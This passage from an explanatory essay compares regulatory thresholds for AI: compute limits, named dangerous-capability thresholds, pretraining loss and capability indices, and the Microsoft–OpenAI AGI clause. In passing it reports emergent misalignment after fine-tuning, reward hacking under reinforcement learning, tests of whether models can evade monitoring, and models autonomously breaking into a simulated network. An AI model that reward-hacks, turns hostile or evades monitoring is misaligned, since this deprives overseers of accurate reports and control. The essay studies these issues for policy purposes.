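| More than $10^{23}$, if the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text | The Commission will usually treat it as a general-purpose model |
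| More than $10^{25}$ | The Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk" |
| More than a third of the original model's total, spent on modifying it | The modifier usually becomes responsible as a maker |

The maker of any general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If the model poses a systemic risk, the maker must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

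A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore reaches $10^{23}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters reaches $10^{25}$ after the same number of tokens.

The figures are only indicative. The guidelines give the example of a speech-transcription model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train but is not general-purpose, even though it generates text, because transcription is all it does well. The Commission can also classify a model below $10^{25}$ as a systemic risk, and a maker can argue that a model above it is not one. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the maker has to make the case, which is a sensible use for a crude number.

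The threshold for modified models is harder to defend as a safety rule. If the original model took $10^{25}$ operations to train, a company could use another $3 \times 10^{24}$ on further training without becoming responsible for the modified model under this test. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects, and that takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

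### Counting computation

Lawmakers like to base rules on training computation because developers can estimate it before training starts and a model can't change it by cheating on tests. It is unclear how closely computation corresponds to what models can do.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave direct evidence that training compute is only loosely related to capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, covers a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses $10^{26}$ operations as its threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, outside the rules.

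The statement covers most models but not all. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the line. The figures include reinforcement learning, which comes after the main training on text.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$, the same as the European one. That would help for a while, but more efficient training would weaken this threshold, as it would Aguirre's proposed cap. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, have estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress ($6^{1.29} \approx 10$).

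A lower line also catches more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objects to a draft American bill that uses $10^{25}$. Sacks thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he also thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. How much this matters depends on what companies above the line have to do. Running some standard tests would be a nuisance to a start-up, but needing a licence could put it out of business.

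### Particular capabilities

The large AI companies take a different approach in their own safety policies, naming a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and committing to stronger safeguards once a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. It also describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps.

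Anthropic has two such thresholds for biology and chemistry, one for existing weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

The restrictions are as specific as the thresholds that trigger them. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that do biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Someone who wants help with a tax return gets nearly the full benefit of the model, which a cap on general capability would prevent.

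Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator, agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The tests are hard to interpret. Models were beating expert virologists on written questions in 2025, yet beginners in a laboratory trial did not complete significantly more of the core tasks with those models' help. A company would have announced the danger too early if it had relied on the written scores, and might announce the next one too late if it relies on the trial.

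Cybersecurity is easier to test because a computer can provide the target and score the attempt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hardest such test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, had 32 steps and simulated a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

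By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

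AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could get into such a network from outside, but strong evidence about what the models can do once they are in. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version. It thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

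The result also shows how quickly the test for a threshold can become too easy. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models have now solved it every time, so it can't measure how much better the next model is. AISI treats the results as a minimum because the models' behaviour suggested that they could do more.

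A rule about cyber ability also can't focus on systems built for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. The dangerous competence is narrow enough to measure, but it comes in a general-purpose model. A regulator who followed Kelly's picture, in which a focused machine has a focused ability, would look for that competence in specialized systems instead.

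The third capability that companies watch is AI research, because models that speed up the development of better models could bring every other threshold closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She thought Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" named in its policy. These disagreements matter because a company that writes a threshold, runs the tests and judges the result has an interest in the answer.

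### Overall capability

A list of dangerous capabilities may be incomplete. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit that needs no list. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of general capability until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures this level by pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

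$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

- $n$ is the number of tokens in the text.
- $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- $L$ is the loss. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve famous mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of only 47 percent.

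Pachocki argues that such small steps have repeatedly brought abilities that nobody predicted. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but the breakthroughs came only after it switched to a better-trained model. Pachocki expects more changes of this kind at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". This is the best argument for general measures. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and had no category for mathematics. Proving theorems is mostly harmless, but the next unpredicted ability could be dangerous.

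The loss has also started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

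Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed several drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score estimated from many benchmarks):

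| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change what developers do. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't want. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that losses depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, so two companies' numbers may not be comparable. Pachocki acknowledges both this problem and the omission of reinforcement learning.

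An index of benchmark scores avoids the main problem because it measures the finished model. But it brings back another problem, since a benchmark can only test abilities that somebody chose to include. Kaplan would combine such an index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

METR has already attempted the third of these at Anthropic. After an 11-week investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's index alone was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training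 computation was not the cause, which is another reason to doubt that computation thresholds will catch rapid progress.

The words "well-specified" matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. METR also thought the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. But it thought further automation could make its estimate too low.

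METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced such models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

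If progress sped up because AI models are helping with AI research, it could keep accelerating, and a limit might need to come soon. If it sped up because one training method arrived late, the faster pace may level off. Both explanations fit the same rise in the overall score, so a regulator would need to know what the models had contributed to the research.

### The AGI clause

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included a rule that depended on general intelligence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows its wording over seven years. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

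Under that definition, somebody would still have to decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether manual work counts. The companies also had opposite interests in the answer, because an early declaration would free OpenAI from its obligations and a late one would extend Microsoft's rights.

They first tried to make the test measurable. According to documents reported in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with generality. A specialised system that designed one very successful drug might qualify, while a highly capable general system might not if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

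In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel's verdict would depend, however, on how its instructions defined AGI. Four months later, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed, while Goldfeder and colleagues argued that truly general intelligence was not feasible. A panel with experts from both groups could have failed to reach a verdict even if they all looked at the same test results.

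The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that under the new terms its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause has ended. The companies replaced a question about intelligence with dates and a cap on payments, which both sides can check.

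Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues had warned about this kind of confusion in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), arguing that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus because people who share a word seem to share a goal. They recommend that researchers choose multiple, more specific goals. The contract supports their claim about consensus, since two companies with every reason to be precise needed at least three versions of the test. It is weaker evidence on whether research should have a general aim, because a goal can be useful to scientists even if it would be unworkable in a contract.

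In 2023 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, warned that the word "intelligence" could mislead governments into making policy that treats AI as intelligent. Most of the rules that followed have avoided this. The AI Act's criteria are based on numbers of tasks and computing operations, and company thresholds are based on what a person could do with a model's help. When AISI tests whether a model can take over a network, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone considers the model intelligent.

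### Choosing a rule for each danger

The differences between the rules are easiest to see with three invented systems:

| | Rule on intended use | Computation above $10^{25}$ | Threshold for biology | Limit on overall capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small program that ranks job applicants | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Small specialist in virology | Applies only if sold for a listed use | Doesn't apply | Applies if somebody tests it | Doesn't apply |
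| Large general model with a new and unlisted danger | Mostly doesn't apply | Probably applies | Doesn't apply | Applies if its score is high enough |

Each rule misses at least one system that another would catch. The hiring program could treat thousands of people unfairly without being capable enough to worry a frontier laboratory. The virology specialist is dangerous but neither large nor general. The third system is the one Pachocki worries about, and only a general measure would draw attention to it.

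General measures therefore make good triggers for testing. A model that passes any one of several thresholds, such as $10^{25}$ operations, a high score on a capability index or a loss well below earlier models', could go through a broad set of tests that includes some open-ended searching for new dangers. Using several thresholds makes up for the faults of each. For example, a threshold on loss would miss o3, but one on capability scores would catch it. A false alarm means extra testing for the developer, which is usually much less serious than missing a dangerous model. Sacks's objection is also much weaker if a start-up has to do nothing more after passing the tests.

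General measures are a poor guide to action. A company can't use a capability score of 149 or a fall in perplexity to decide whether to screen DNA orders, patch its customers' networks or restrict who can use the model. Results like AISI's do help with such decisions. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to take outdated systems offline and to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier out of date.

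Timing matters as much as the choice of measure. Approval for an intended use normally comes before a product goes on sale, which is early enough to protect patients and job applicants but too late for risks that arise inside the developer. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and that the company had finished training three of them between July and October. Kaplan proposes that companies wait before they deploy a frontier model internally to help develop its successor. For that to be more than a delay, they would have to use the time to test the model for the capabilities that worry them, and show the results to somebody outside the company.
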